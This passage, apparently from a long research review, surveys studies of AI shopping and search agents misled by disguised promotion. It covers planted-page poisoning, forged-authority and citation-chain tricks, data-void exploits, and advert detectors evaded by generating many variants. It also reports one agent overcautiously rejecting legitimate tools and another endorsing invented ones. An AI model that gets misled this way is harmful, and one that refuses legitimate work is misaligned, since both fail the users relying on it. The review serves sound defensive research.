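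Giving weight to these claims is reasonable if they are true, since popular products may well be better. But "Recommended by audio experts" is not evidence of quality if sellers of bad products are just as likely to write it. GPT-4o gave more weight to relevant experts. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for one from suitable experts. However, it apparently did not account for the possibility that an unnamed expert in a sales description does not exist.

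Sellers can also use software to search for product descriptions that make AI shopping agents more likely to buy. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a product's description and its competitors' sales, and told it to rewrite the description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a few added more than 20 points.

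Much more recent models have also taken a salesperson's word. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tested models on 100 sales-call transcripts from a benchmark of business tasks. The models had to decide whether each customer was worth pursuing, based partly on whether the order fitted the customer's budget and whether the company could install it in time. The sales representative promised timely installation in every call and said the price was within budget in 76. In 31 deals, the company's price list or installation policy contradicted one of these assurances. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, approved 87 to 97 percent of these deals.

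Balakavi, who works for the company AmpUp, attributes this to persuasion rather than a lack of information. The evidence for that is weak because the models saw only the transcripts. Without the price list, even a suspicious reader could not have known which assurances were false. Nearly all the failing deals included a false assurance, so there were almost no failing deals without one for comparison, and Balakavi accepts that the design doesn't prove cause.

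In a further test, GPT-4o mini had the price list and the policy. It found more of the bad deals but also began to reject good ones, and its share of fully correct answers fell from 41 to 18 percent. It was no better calibrated than before, because it now doubted nearly every deal after previously believing nearly every representative. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, though under somewhat different conditions. It had the price list and answered a separate question about each requirement, and it got 76 percent fully right, close to the 80 percent that ordinary code achieved from the facts it had extracted. Strong models can evidently overrule a salesperson when they have something to check the claims against, which they may not have for an obscure product.

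### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

A model might follow a self-interested source because it can't tell that the advice is bad, or because it doesn't stop to ask. Robinson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a study first posted in February 2026 and revised in October. They tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as agents in three kinds of task:

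- **Web navigation.** The agent followed links between real websites to find a safe download of a pirated video game without reaching a virus.
- **Shopping.** It chose the best of four real listings for an item, one of which was a scam.
- **Code.** It chose which of four proposed changes would repair a security flaw.

A second model, GPT-5, sent the agent suggestions. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

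Without an adviser, the agents solved about 71 percent of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and harmful advice lowered it to about 31 percent. In the shopping task, harmful advice lowered the success rate by 46 percentage points. Models that usually did well at a task were not reliably better at it under harmful advice. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.28, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 10 points in the code task and 75 in web navigation.

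The researchers then asked the agents to rate the suggested action from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (ideal). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, and all six models could tell them apart. Models that could recognise bad advice therefore did not reliably resist it. The two abilities may still be related, since Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best at telling harmful suggestions from helpful ones and also lost the least to harmful advice. The published comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show how often an agent followed a suggestion it had rated as harmful. Asking for a rating may also have prompted a judgment that the agent would not otherwise have made.

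To make agents use that judgment, Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness. One copy of the model works out which action the adviser is recommending. A second copy rates that action without seeing the adviser's message, so persuasive wording can't affect it. A third chooses an action with no advice at all. If the adviser and the third copy disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when

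λ > τ

Here λ is an estimate of the adviser's usefulness and τ is the agent's usual success rate, both between 0 and 1. The estimate starts at 0.5, and the first rating, *v*, changes it to

λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × |v| × [(1 + v)/2 − 0.5]

By Bayes' rule, the term (1 + v)/2 is the probability that the adviser is benevolent. A first suggestion with the average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises λ to about 0.57. An agent that succeeds 71 percent of the time would still ignore the suggestion. Even a perfect rating would raise λ only to 0.75.

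With the harness, harmful advice lowered the agent's performance by about 4 points instead of 41, but helpful advice raised it by only about 3 points instead of 20, as one would expect if the agent rarely followed advice. Ignoring all advice would leave performance unchanged, so on these figures the harness is hardly better than that. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative worked less well, because harmful advice still lowered performance by about 22 points and helpful advice raised it by only about 4.

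There were only 24 tasks, and a sponsor differs from an adviser whose only goal is to make the agent fail, since many advertised products are good. Still, the idea of judging a proposal apart from the sales pitch could apply to sponsored articles. Although none of these studies tried it, one copy of a model could extract an article's factual claims, and another could look for independent evidence of them without reading the article.

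### Detecting advertising in text

A separate program could flag advertising before a model reads it. The filters for training data described earlier do this crudely. Much of the newer research is about detecting adverts that a chatbot's operator might insert into its answers, and these detectors might also be useful on web pages.

Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) started this work in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* by collecting answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat. They used GPT-4 to insert adverts into some of the answers and trained detectors to find them. The dataset became the basis of a contest at Touché, an annual series of text analysis competitions, where teams tried to hide adverts in answers and to detect them.

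In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to detect the adverts in the original dataset, and it classified about 98 percent of unseen examples correctly. When they had another model write adverts in a wider range of styles, the detector found only about a third. Training on more varied adverts raised this to about 90 percent. The team then generated ten versions of each advert and kept the one the improved detector rated least likely to be an advert, as an advertiser with access to a detector could do. This lowered the detector's success rate to about 50 percent.

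The best detector in the 2025 contest had an F1 score of 0.773. It found 76 percent of the adverts, and 79 percent of the answers it flagged contained one. The runner-up found fewer than half of the adverts, but 98 percent of the answers it flagged contained one. An entry based on Llama 3.1 found almost none.

Detectors have improved since then. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on a larger dataset, with nearly 14,000 adverts, and then varied how the adverts were written. Overt adverts used very positive language or took up much of the answer, while covert ones might mention a product as one option among several. Some adverts appealed to emotion and others gave reasons. The table shows the share of adverts that four of the detectors found in two groups: adverts like those in their training data, and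 covert adverts that gave reasons and were written by newer language models.

| Detector | Familiar adverts | Covert adverts, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, marking individual words | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, marking individual words | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, comparing pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Covert adverts were harder to find in all 28 comparisons, significantly so in 26. The strongest detector's performance barely dropped, but the one needing the least computing power, which could run on an ordinary phone or laptop, missed more than half of the covert adverts. Touché's 2026 contest, *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, used the same dataset and added two tasks: marking exactly where an advert begins and ends, and removing it without damaging the rest of the answer.

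### What accuracy on synthetic adverts leaves unknown

Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real adverts from chatbot answers, so all these figures come from adverts that language models wrote on request. In a sample answer that Touché published, the user asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker. The answer describes three and then turns to a tea bottle from the company Bird & Blend. A detector can succeed here by noticing the change in subject and tone, but a sponsored feature has no such change because the sponsor's message shapes the whole article.

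Answers labelled as free of advertising may still reflect disguised promotion. The label means only that the researchers added no adverts. The search engines generated these answers from web pages, and many of the questions were about things to buy. The three coffee makers in the example may have come from an affiliate ranking or a paid review. If so, the detector learned to treat text influenced by disguised promotion as normal.

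The tests also do not show how many genuine articles a detector would wrongly flag. The comparison text came from search engines and included no enthusiastic reviews by independent journalists. Almost a third of the answers contained adverts, but when paid articles are rare, a detector with even a fairly low false-alarm rate can flag more genuine articles than paid ones, as the earlier calculation for news sites showed.

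Papadogiannakis and colleagues tested a detector on real advertorials. These were pages on other websites that people reached by clicking adverts on news sites. The study left out paid articles on the news outlets' own pages. The detector searched for features in the page's code, such as fake comment sections and customer testimonials, and for 103 phrases from legal disclaimers, but otherwise made little use of the prose. It then checked the website's reputation with security services, and flagged a page only if both checks counted against it.

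On 731 pages it hadn't seen, the detector found 137 of 229 advertorials and raised no false alarms. The other 502 pages were ordinary adverts, so the test shows that the detector can tell advertorials from plain adverts but provides little evidence about whether it can tell them from journalism. The people who labelled the pages also relied mainly on disclaimers and layout, most of which text extraction would remove before a language model trained on the page.

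Like the audit proposed earlier, a detector needs evidence of payment from outside the text, because a paid reviewer and an independent one may write the same paragraph. Even if a detector restored every missing label, a model would still have to take the labels into account, and the shopping agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" only slightly.

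## Controlled tests of search agents on planted pages

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave the model the text to read. A search agent, a language model that can search the web and open pages, chooses what to read and can check other sources. To test one safely, researchers plant promotional pages among real search results in a private copy of the web, then check whether the agent recommends what the pages promote. The results depend heavily on the test's design; Gemini 3 Flash, for example, did worst of 13 models in one test and best of 12 in another.

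### From being cited to being recommended

This research grew out of a marketing question about how to make a page more visible in AI-generated answers. *GEO* (2023) introduced the idea of generative engine optimisation and reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40 percent. The changes that helped included adding citations, statistics and references to authorities, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Later studies automated the rewriting (*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, 2025) or applied it to online shopping (*E-GEO*, 2025).

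Visibility is a poor measure of trust, because an answer can cite a page while rejecting its claims. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether a bad page led to a bad answer. It added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the end of a list of five real search results. Its 300 cases covered five risks, including sponsored advertising. When 17 models answered directly from a single search, the added page led to a bad answer in an average of 65.3 percent of the advertising cases. The study kept only cases that could already mislead a small model, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary searches go wrong.

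GPT-4.1 mini did worst, with a failure rate of 90.5 percent across all five risks. The rate fell to 57.4 percent when the same model ran as a "deep research" agent, which searches several times before writing. In another setup, forcing it to make nine searches instead of three cut the rate from 49.9 to 36.7 percent. Searching more gives an agent more chances to find pages that contradict the bad one.

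Dong and colleagues also examined 8,933 ordinary top-ranked search results and classed 4.3 percent as content farms or similarly unreliable sites.

### SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test of whether search agents endorse brands promoted on planted pages. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers created pages promoting a named brand, such as GlucoBalance Pro, an invented supplement for people with type 2 diabetes. The agent saw up to ten Google results per search, with planted pages replacing one or three of the real ones. It could then search again, and if the new wording was different enough, it saw only real pages.

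A language model judged the answers. An answer counted as an endorsement if it recommended the brand or treated it as a legitimate choice, even with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". Mentioning the brand only to reject it did not count. After the researchers corrected one judging error, none of the 572 answers given without planted pages endorsed a promoted brand.

Each model answered every question under six conditions. Three used technical tricks, such as text hidden from human visitors to the page, and succeeded only 0.3 to 2.4 percent of the time on average. The other three were closer to disguised promotion. In the first, a single page with forged authority recommended the brand. In the second, three apparently unrelated sources recommended it. In the third, the sources also cited one another. The table shows how often each model endorsed the brand.

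| Model | All six conditions | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Chain of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
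| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Average* | *13.4%* | *14.2%* | *24.8%* | *37.2%* |

The first column understates the risk from disguised promotion because half of the conditions were tricks that rarely worked. The last three columns alone average 25.4 percent across all models and 55.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Each percentage in those columns comes from 44 answers, so one answer changes it by 2.3 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

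The subject mattered too. Chains of citations succeeded in 65.7 percent of consumer technology cases but only 18.2 percent of finance cases.

The models that resisted did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some pages as looking coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.36 times per question, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times per question and still endorsed the brand more often than either.

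A planted page can influence an answer even when the answer does not endorse the brand. Chen and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the promoter's aim, then subtracted the same model's score on the same question without planted pages. Among the answers that resisted a chain of citations, 15.0 percent had still moved by at least 0.3.

### Distinct sources and repeated ones

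Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash to test whether repetition or variety of sources increased endorsement. In the apparent-agreement condition, the endorsement rate rose from 39 percent with one source to 55 percent with two distinct sources and 77 percent with three. It also rose steeply for chains of citations, but stayed about the same when the extra pages were copies of the same institutional source. Moving three planted pages up or down the search results made no statistically clear difference.

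This seems to contradict the earlier test by Schuster and colleagues, in which showing a table twice made all 13 models switch to a less trusted source's answer, but the designs differ in several ways. In that test, the model saw only a few bare tables and had to choose between two answers, so a duplicate made up a large part of its evidence. In SearchGEO, at least seven of the ten results were real pages, and the agent could recommend anything. Schuster and colleagues also measured changes in probability, which can reveal an influence too small to change a recommendation.

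In SearchGEO, the repeated page came from an institution, while the distinct sources included forums and news articles, so the comparison changed the kind of source as well as the number. Each new source also had new text, so the varied wording may have mattered as much as the number of source names. SearchGEO did not test the common case of several differently named sites running identical text.

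Like the reprints discussed earlier, three planted pages from one promoter are no better evidence than one. Gemini 3 Flash was about twice as likely to endorse the brand when given three pages as when given one, but it had no direct way to detect that the three shared an author.

Other studies suggest that one page is sometimes enough. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, a single false document raised the share of reports that adopted its conclusion from 0 to 54.7 percent, averaged over six combinations of software and model. The share was 61.0 percent with three documents and 58.3 percent with five. For Gemini Deep Research, it rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three, which is closer to how the agent in SearchGEO behaved. In *DRNOISE* (2026), one plausible document with a conflicting answer cut the accuracy of a research agent based on GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points.

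The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes work in which follow-up searches often weakened the effect of a single planted page, while coordinated entries in the results of every search were much more effective. One possible remedy is to combine repeated evidence before it reaches the model. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) does this for product reviews, merging claims about the same attributes so that reviews that add no new information have less influence on the ranking.

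### A test that reverses the ranking

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, took real search results, mostly in Chinese, for 225 products and replaced the main brand on the top three pages with an invented one. They left the web addresses and surrounding text unchanged and counted how often each model's answer included the invented brand. Answers that included it nearly always recommended it.

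Of the 12 models, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand least often, at 13.3 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had endorsed nothing in SearchGEO, recommended it 49.8 percent of the time. The highest rate was 73.8 percent.

Chen and colleagues' pages came from unfamiliar addresses and made claims that a suspicious reader might question. Luo and Chen's pages were ordinary apart from the brand name, so a model that checks for signs of coordination had much less to detect. The model also had to answer from the pages provided instead of searching again. These differences may explain the reversal, though neither study tested this. The 0.0 percent result in SearchGEO does not mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists disguised promotion in general.

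Prior knowledge seems to have protected the models. On average, they recommended the invented brand in 22.8 percent of cases for phones and computers, where a few famous companies dominate, compared with 81.7 percent for restaurants.

The effect of position also differed from that in SearchGEO. Among open-weight models, a single altered page had a substantial effect at the top of the results but misled the models only 1 to 4 percent of the time in any lower position.

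### Newer models

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more agents in September, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents answered 120 shopping questions using a collection of about 72,000 real pages and 770 planted ones. Each invented brand came with one false claim, presented as a bare assertion, inside a guide or review, or with apparent supporting evidence. The researchers ran every test with an ordinary prompt and with one that urged caution. The table shows how often three of the models recommended an invented brand after coming across it, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the cautious one.

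| Model | Bare assertion | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |

The middle column is the closest to a sponsored feature or an affiliate ranking. These rates are not directly comparable with SearchGEO's because the questions and pages differ and these rates count even "worth considering" as a recommendation. They still show that the problem persisted in much stronger models.

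The cautious prompt made agents look for independent evidence more often, but they still found it in only about 17 percent of cases, up from 2 percent. With that prompt, they checked equally often at all three levels. Yet across the ten models, recommendations of the invented brand rose from 28.6 percent when the pages made bare assertions to 38.6 percent when they offered apparent evidence. Checking seems to have changed the agents' minds less often when the planted page looked well supported, although very few cases allowed a direct test.

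Evidence on reasoning is mixed. In Luo and Chen's experiment, turning reasoning on raised the rate at which two fairly small models recommended the invented brand by 9 and 18 points. Bi and colleagues found that reasoning had the opposite effect in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, with reductions of about 9 to 20 points. Bi and colleagues' agents could use reasoning to plan further searches, while Luo and Chen's models could only reason about the same altered pages.

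### Warnings, filters and checks

Chen and colleagues tried a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, which publishes security advice. The prompt instructed agents to examine sources, treat web content as potentially hostile and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. Across the six conditions, endorsement fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7.

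The prompt did not help Gemini against chains of citations, where the rate was 65.9 percent without it and 68.2 percent with it. An instruction to find several sources is of limited use when the promoter has supplied several. Running Gemini inside the standard version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, raised its endorsement of pages with forged authority from 27.3 to 59.1 percent. OpenClaw reduced endorsement by the other two models, so developers can't assume a set-up that protects one model will protect another.

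Warnings did worse in other tests. In *SafeSearch*, a reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. Having GPT-4.1 mini screen each page before the agent saw it roughly halved the failure rate, even though it caught only 44.2 percent of the bad pages. When the same model was answering a question, it often relied on such pages, even though it could recognise some of them when screening. Luo and Chen found that telling commercial models to be sceptical made them, on average, 24 points more likely to recommend the invented brand.

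A more specific instruction worked better in Wen, Liu and colleagues' *SafeGEO* (2026). The study resembles native advertising unusually closely because some of its seller-controlled pages posed as independent buyer's guides. Each promoted a product that was a poor choice for the user, often because it failed a stated requirement. Gemma 4 31B ranked the product in its top three in 3.4 percent of cases when the seller's page was truthful and in 80.7 percent when the page posed as an independent guide, although all the other sources remained truthful.

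Wen and colleagues compared five defences on eight realistic kinds of manipulation. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the top three under three of them.

| Defence | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ask for clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Ask for reasons and citations | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
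| Check evidence for and against before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

The last defence made the model list supporting and conflicting evidence for each product before choosing. This helped most, which fits the earlier suggestion that instructions should tell a model what to check. Asking for citations was much less reliable, perhaps because a model can cite the seller's own page. Even with the best defence, the model chose unsuitable products far more often than it did when the pages were truthful.

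Gemma still recommended the product among its top three 58.6 percent of the time when its answer recognised the product's main shortcoming, compared with 92.8 percent when its answer overlooked it.

### Rejecting legitimate products

A model could score 0.0 percent on endorsement by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues checked for this failure in a smaller test about OpenClaw add-ons, called skills. The questions were about high-stakes tasks such as payroll and financial trading, and the planted pages promoted skills that did not exist.

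With only real search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions. For eight of them, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or the idea of using one of its skills. GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers to all ten. When the researchers added the planted pages, Claude rejected every invented skill, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended every one and supplied the command to install it.

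Neither model distinguished well between real and invented options. Claude's caution protected users from the false pages but also kept it from giving some useful answers, while GPT-5.4 mini was helpful but also endorsed products that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini had endorsed almost nothing in the main test, so its resistance there may have depended on knowing the established alternatives. Across OpenClaw and two similar systems, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

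Claude was overly cautious in a fairly narrow set of cases. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that they only required reading information, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, though it still usually failed to give a useful answer. It made no false rejections in 11 clean tests involving another assistant and ordinary developer tools.

Some defences against planted pages also make answers less useful. Luo and Chen tested two filters that removed recommendations lacking support from the model's prior knowledge or from other answers. The filters reduced the number of invented brands but also suppressed 52 to 79 percent of legitimate recommendations. In Bi and colleagues' tests, a prompt urging caution lowered the usefulness of answers for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a two-point scale, and led the models to process about a quarter more text.

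### How closely planted pages resemble paid articles

SearchGEO assumes that the promoter has already got its pages into the search results. If this happened in 5 percent of relevant searches, then at an endorsement rate of 37.2 percent, users would be misled in about 1.9 percent of all relevant searches. The 5 percent is only an example, because the experiment was not designed to measure how often promoters get their pages into the results.

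Chen and colleagues also excluded real high-authority websites and gave every planted page a plausible but fictional address. Advertisers can pay for placement on a real, trusted news domain. *GEOHunter* (2026) points out that commercial operators can also publish on platforms that AI search engines already trust. A sponsored article in a well-known newspaper might therefore persuade an agent more often than SearchGEO's pages did.

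Luo and Chen's method comes closer, because the altered pages kept their real addresses. About a fifth of the pages they collected were editorial, a category that includes licensed news media but also companies' own websites. Comparing the same brand swap on newspaper and forum pages would show how much a trusted address adds to its effect.

The invented brands may have made the agents harder to persuade. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that generative search ranked a page 0.44 positions higher with its real brand and product than with an invented brand. A less popular real brand still ranked 0.19 positions higher than an invented one. A company with an established name might therefore benefit more from a sponsored article than the experiments with invented brands suggest.

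Many sponsored articles make milder claims than the planted pages did, and some promote good products. SearchGEO also didn't compare pages labelled as sponsored with unlabelled ones, so its results don't show whether an agent would use a disclosure that remained after text extraction.

Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, inserted a single, unpromotional mention of an invented brand into each of 1,000 informational articles. The questions named no brand, but in the most successful condition 62.7 percent of answers mentioned the inserted one. That condition used questions based on the articles themselves and a collection small enough to make the right passage easy to find, so the rate on the open web would probably be much lower. The experiment counted mentions rather than endorsements, though a mention may be all that an unknown company wants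 when it pays for a sentence in someone else's article.

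## What deployed AI search cites and how it has been fooled

In laboratory tests, researchers plant the promotional pages that search agents find. Public AI search services retrieve sources from the open web, so anyone can record what they cite, or publish something false and check whether it appears in an answer. Three companies in the marketing business have published large counts of citations. Two of their figures differ widely but can both be right, because they count different things. One company puts press releases at 0.04 percent of citations, and another finds that 25.4 percent of citations lead to pages with a disclosed commercial interest.

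### Three counts of commercial sources

Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, analysed more than 25 million links from answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its May 2026 press release, *Earned Media Consistently Drives AI Citations, Holding at 84%*, reports that paid and advertorial content made up 0.3 percent of citations and journalism 27 percent. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today* gives the figure for press releases as 1.1 percent.

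BuzzStream, which sells software for pitching stories to journalists, analyzed 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google services in *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations*. The citations came from the week starting 27 January 2026, and press releases on syndication sites such as Yahoo and MSN made up 0.04 percent of them.

GetCited is a Berlin agency that places comparison articles on media sites so that AI assistants will recommend its clients. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, describes the agency's analysis of 106,758 citations from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity in April. Software opened each cited page in a browser and looked for 22 signs of commercial content, such as affiliate disclosures and advertising labels. It also checked for known shopping sections of news sites. Of the citations, 25.4 percent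 went to pages with a disclosed commercial interest.

| | Muck Rack | BuzzStream | GetCited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Consumer questions about 17 industries | Questions about major brands in 10 industries | Which product or service to choose, in 748 categories |
| What counts | Paid and advertorial content; press releases on any site | Press releases on syndication sites | Pages that disclose affiliate links, partners or advertising |
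| Share of citations | 0.3%; 1.1% | 0.04% | 25.4% |
| What the company sells | PR software | Outreach software | Placement of comparison articles |

BuzzStream's 0.04 percent is the smallest of its three figures for press releases. Newswires such as PR Newswire supplied another 0.21 percent and companies' own newsrooms 2.98 percent, for a total of about 3.2 percent. On ChatGPT, newsrooms alone supplied 18.15 percent. When asked what products and services Target offers, ChatGPT cited a 2015 press release about a deal between Target and CVS Health.

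How often AI search cites affiliate content depends heavily on the question. GetCited asked questions such as "what pet insurance do experts recommend?", which lead to rankings and reviews, and publishers often earn commission on those. In BuzzStream's data, affiliate, review and list articles made up 39 percent of news citations for questions about a purchase decision, but 1.5 percent for informational questions. News supplied about 18 percent of all citations for the purchase questions, so affiliate-style articles on news sites made up roughly 7 percent of the total. GetCited found affiliate disclosures on 21.4 percent of the cited pages it scanned, but it included sites that don't publish news and asked about whole product categories, while BuzzStream mostly compared two brands.

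GetCited and Muck Rack also define their categories differently. GetCited counts a Forbes Advisor ranking that earns commission as commercial, while Muck Rack would probably count it as journalism. Muck Rack classifies 99 percent of citations as "non-paid", but these are not necessarily independent. It classifies only 84 percent as "earned", and companies' own pages account for most of the difference. Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* (2025) defines even "earned" to include the corporate blog of any company other than the one in the question, so a rival's blog post could qualify.

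None of the three methods can find a paid article that looks exactly like an unpaid one. If a newspaper runs a company's article without a label, Muck Rack would count it as journalism, BuzzStream as editorial and GetCited as free of commercial ties. BuzzStream concedes that some sites repost press releases without labelling them. If companies had secretly paid for 1.1 percent of the journalism that the models cited, the true share of paid content would be 0.6 percent of all citations, double the 0.3 percent that Muck Rack reported.

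Counting citations by domain can misclassify press releases as news. GlobeNewswire distributed Muck Rack's own press release, and a copy appeared on the domain of Folsom Local News. The copy names GlobeNewswire in its first line, but an analyst who looked only at the domain would record it as local news.

Other errors inflate GetCited's figure. Its software mistook phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans" for advertising labels, although it found such labels on only 1.8 percent of citations. Counting each page once, rather than each citation, lowers the share with commercial ties from 25.4 to 20.5 percent, so these pages were cited about a third more often than other pages, perhaps simply because large review sites rank well in search.

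Commercial pages can reach most users even when they make up a modest share of citations. Because ChatGPT cited an average of 19 sources per answer, 91 percent of its answers included at least one page with a disclosed commercial interest. Such pages made up most of the sources in only 5 percent of its answers, compared with 17 percent of Perplexity's.

Each company's result suits its business. Muck Rack and BuzzStream help clients win press coverage, and both report that AI services mostly cite unpaid coverage. GetCited sells placement in comparison articles and reports that AI services often cite such articles. These commercial interests are a reason to check the companies' methods, and none of the figures should be treated as an independent audit. None of the three measured how much a cited page affected the answer.

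### How quickly citations change

These shares can change several-fold within months. In Muck Rack's data, press releases rose from 1.2 percent of citations in July 2025 to about 6 percent in December, then fell to 1.1 percent by the following May. McCormick (2026), in *What is AI actually reading*, quotes Muck Rack's explanation that ChatGPT had begun citing press releases less often. A company that bought wire distribution in December because of that month's figures might have seen little benefit by spring.

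ChatGPT also began showing far fewer citations in March 2026 and moved back towards its earlier level in May, according to the search-marketing company seoClarity. The marketing agency Tinuiti describes an abrupt move away from Reddit in ChatGPT's citations. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90 percent while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. If so, the counts from January to May may no longer describe ChatGPT well. The drop would affect sponsored features on publishers' sites as well as their reporting, so it doesn't show whether promotion now makes up more or less of ChatGPT's sources.

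Citation counts also miss whatever a model learned in training. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When the models knew something about a story from before their training cutoff, 92 percent of their answers gave no source. Counting links would also miss a claim that a model had learned from an old press release.

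### Live tests with invented claims

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. It ranked him first and cited a South Dakota championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says he was following up a tip that people were doing this all over the internet.

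The article should have been easy to doubt, because it appeared on the website of the man it praised. That made the self-interest evident even without a disclosure label, but the three services repeated the claim anyway. They also had no competing sources to check it against. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no search interest in the subject, and a subject like that is easy to dominate.

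*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI search repeats or links to a page planted in a data void, a subject on which the web has little or no content. The researchers found or created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31 percent of answers. The figure was 42.3 percent when the page was on an old domain or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to search engines.

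Guerra and colleagues count any appearance of the content as a success, even with a warning, so the 31 percent success rate does not measure how often the models endorsed it. Only 26.8 percent of the content that the models cited or used came with a warning. Sceptical questions lowered the success rate slightly, but the study was too small to detect small or moderate differences between models or between tones of question.

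The study assumes that users already have a reason to ask about the subject. In one example, somebody recommends an invented supplement on a parents' forum, and a parent then asks a chatbot whether it is safe. Ordinary advertising also gives people a reason to ask when it makes them curious about an unfamiliar brand.

### Subjects that failed to spread

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, also tested subjects on which a new article had to compete. In April 2026 they wrote about a made-up concept, a made-up product and an opinion on a subject already widely discussed. They published an article on each at nine sites that AI services often cite, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They then questioned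 ten AI search services daily for a week.

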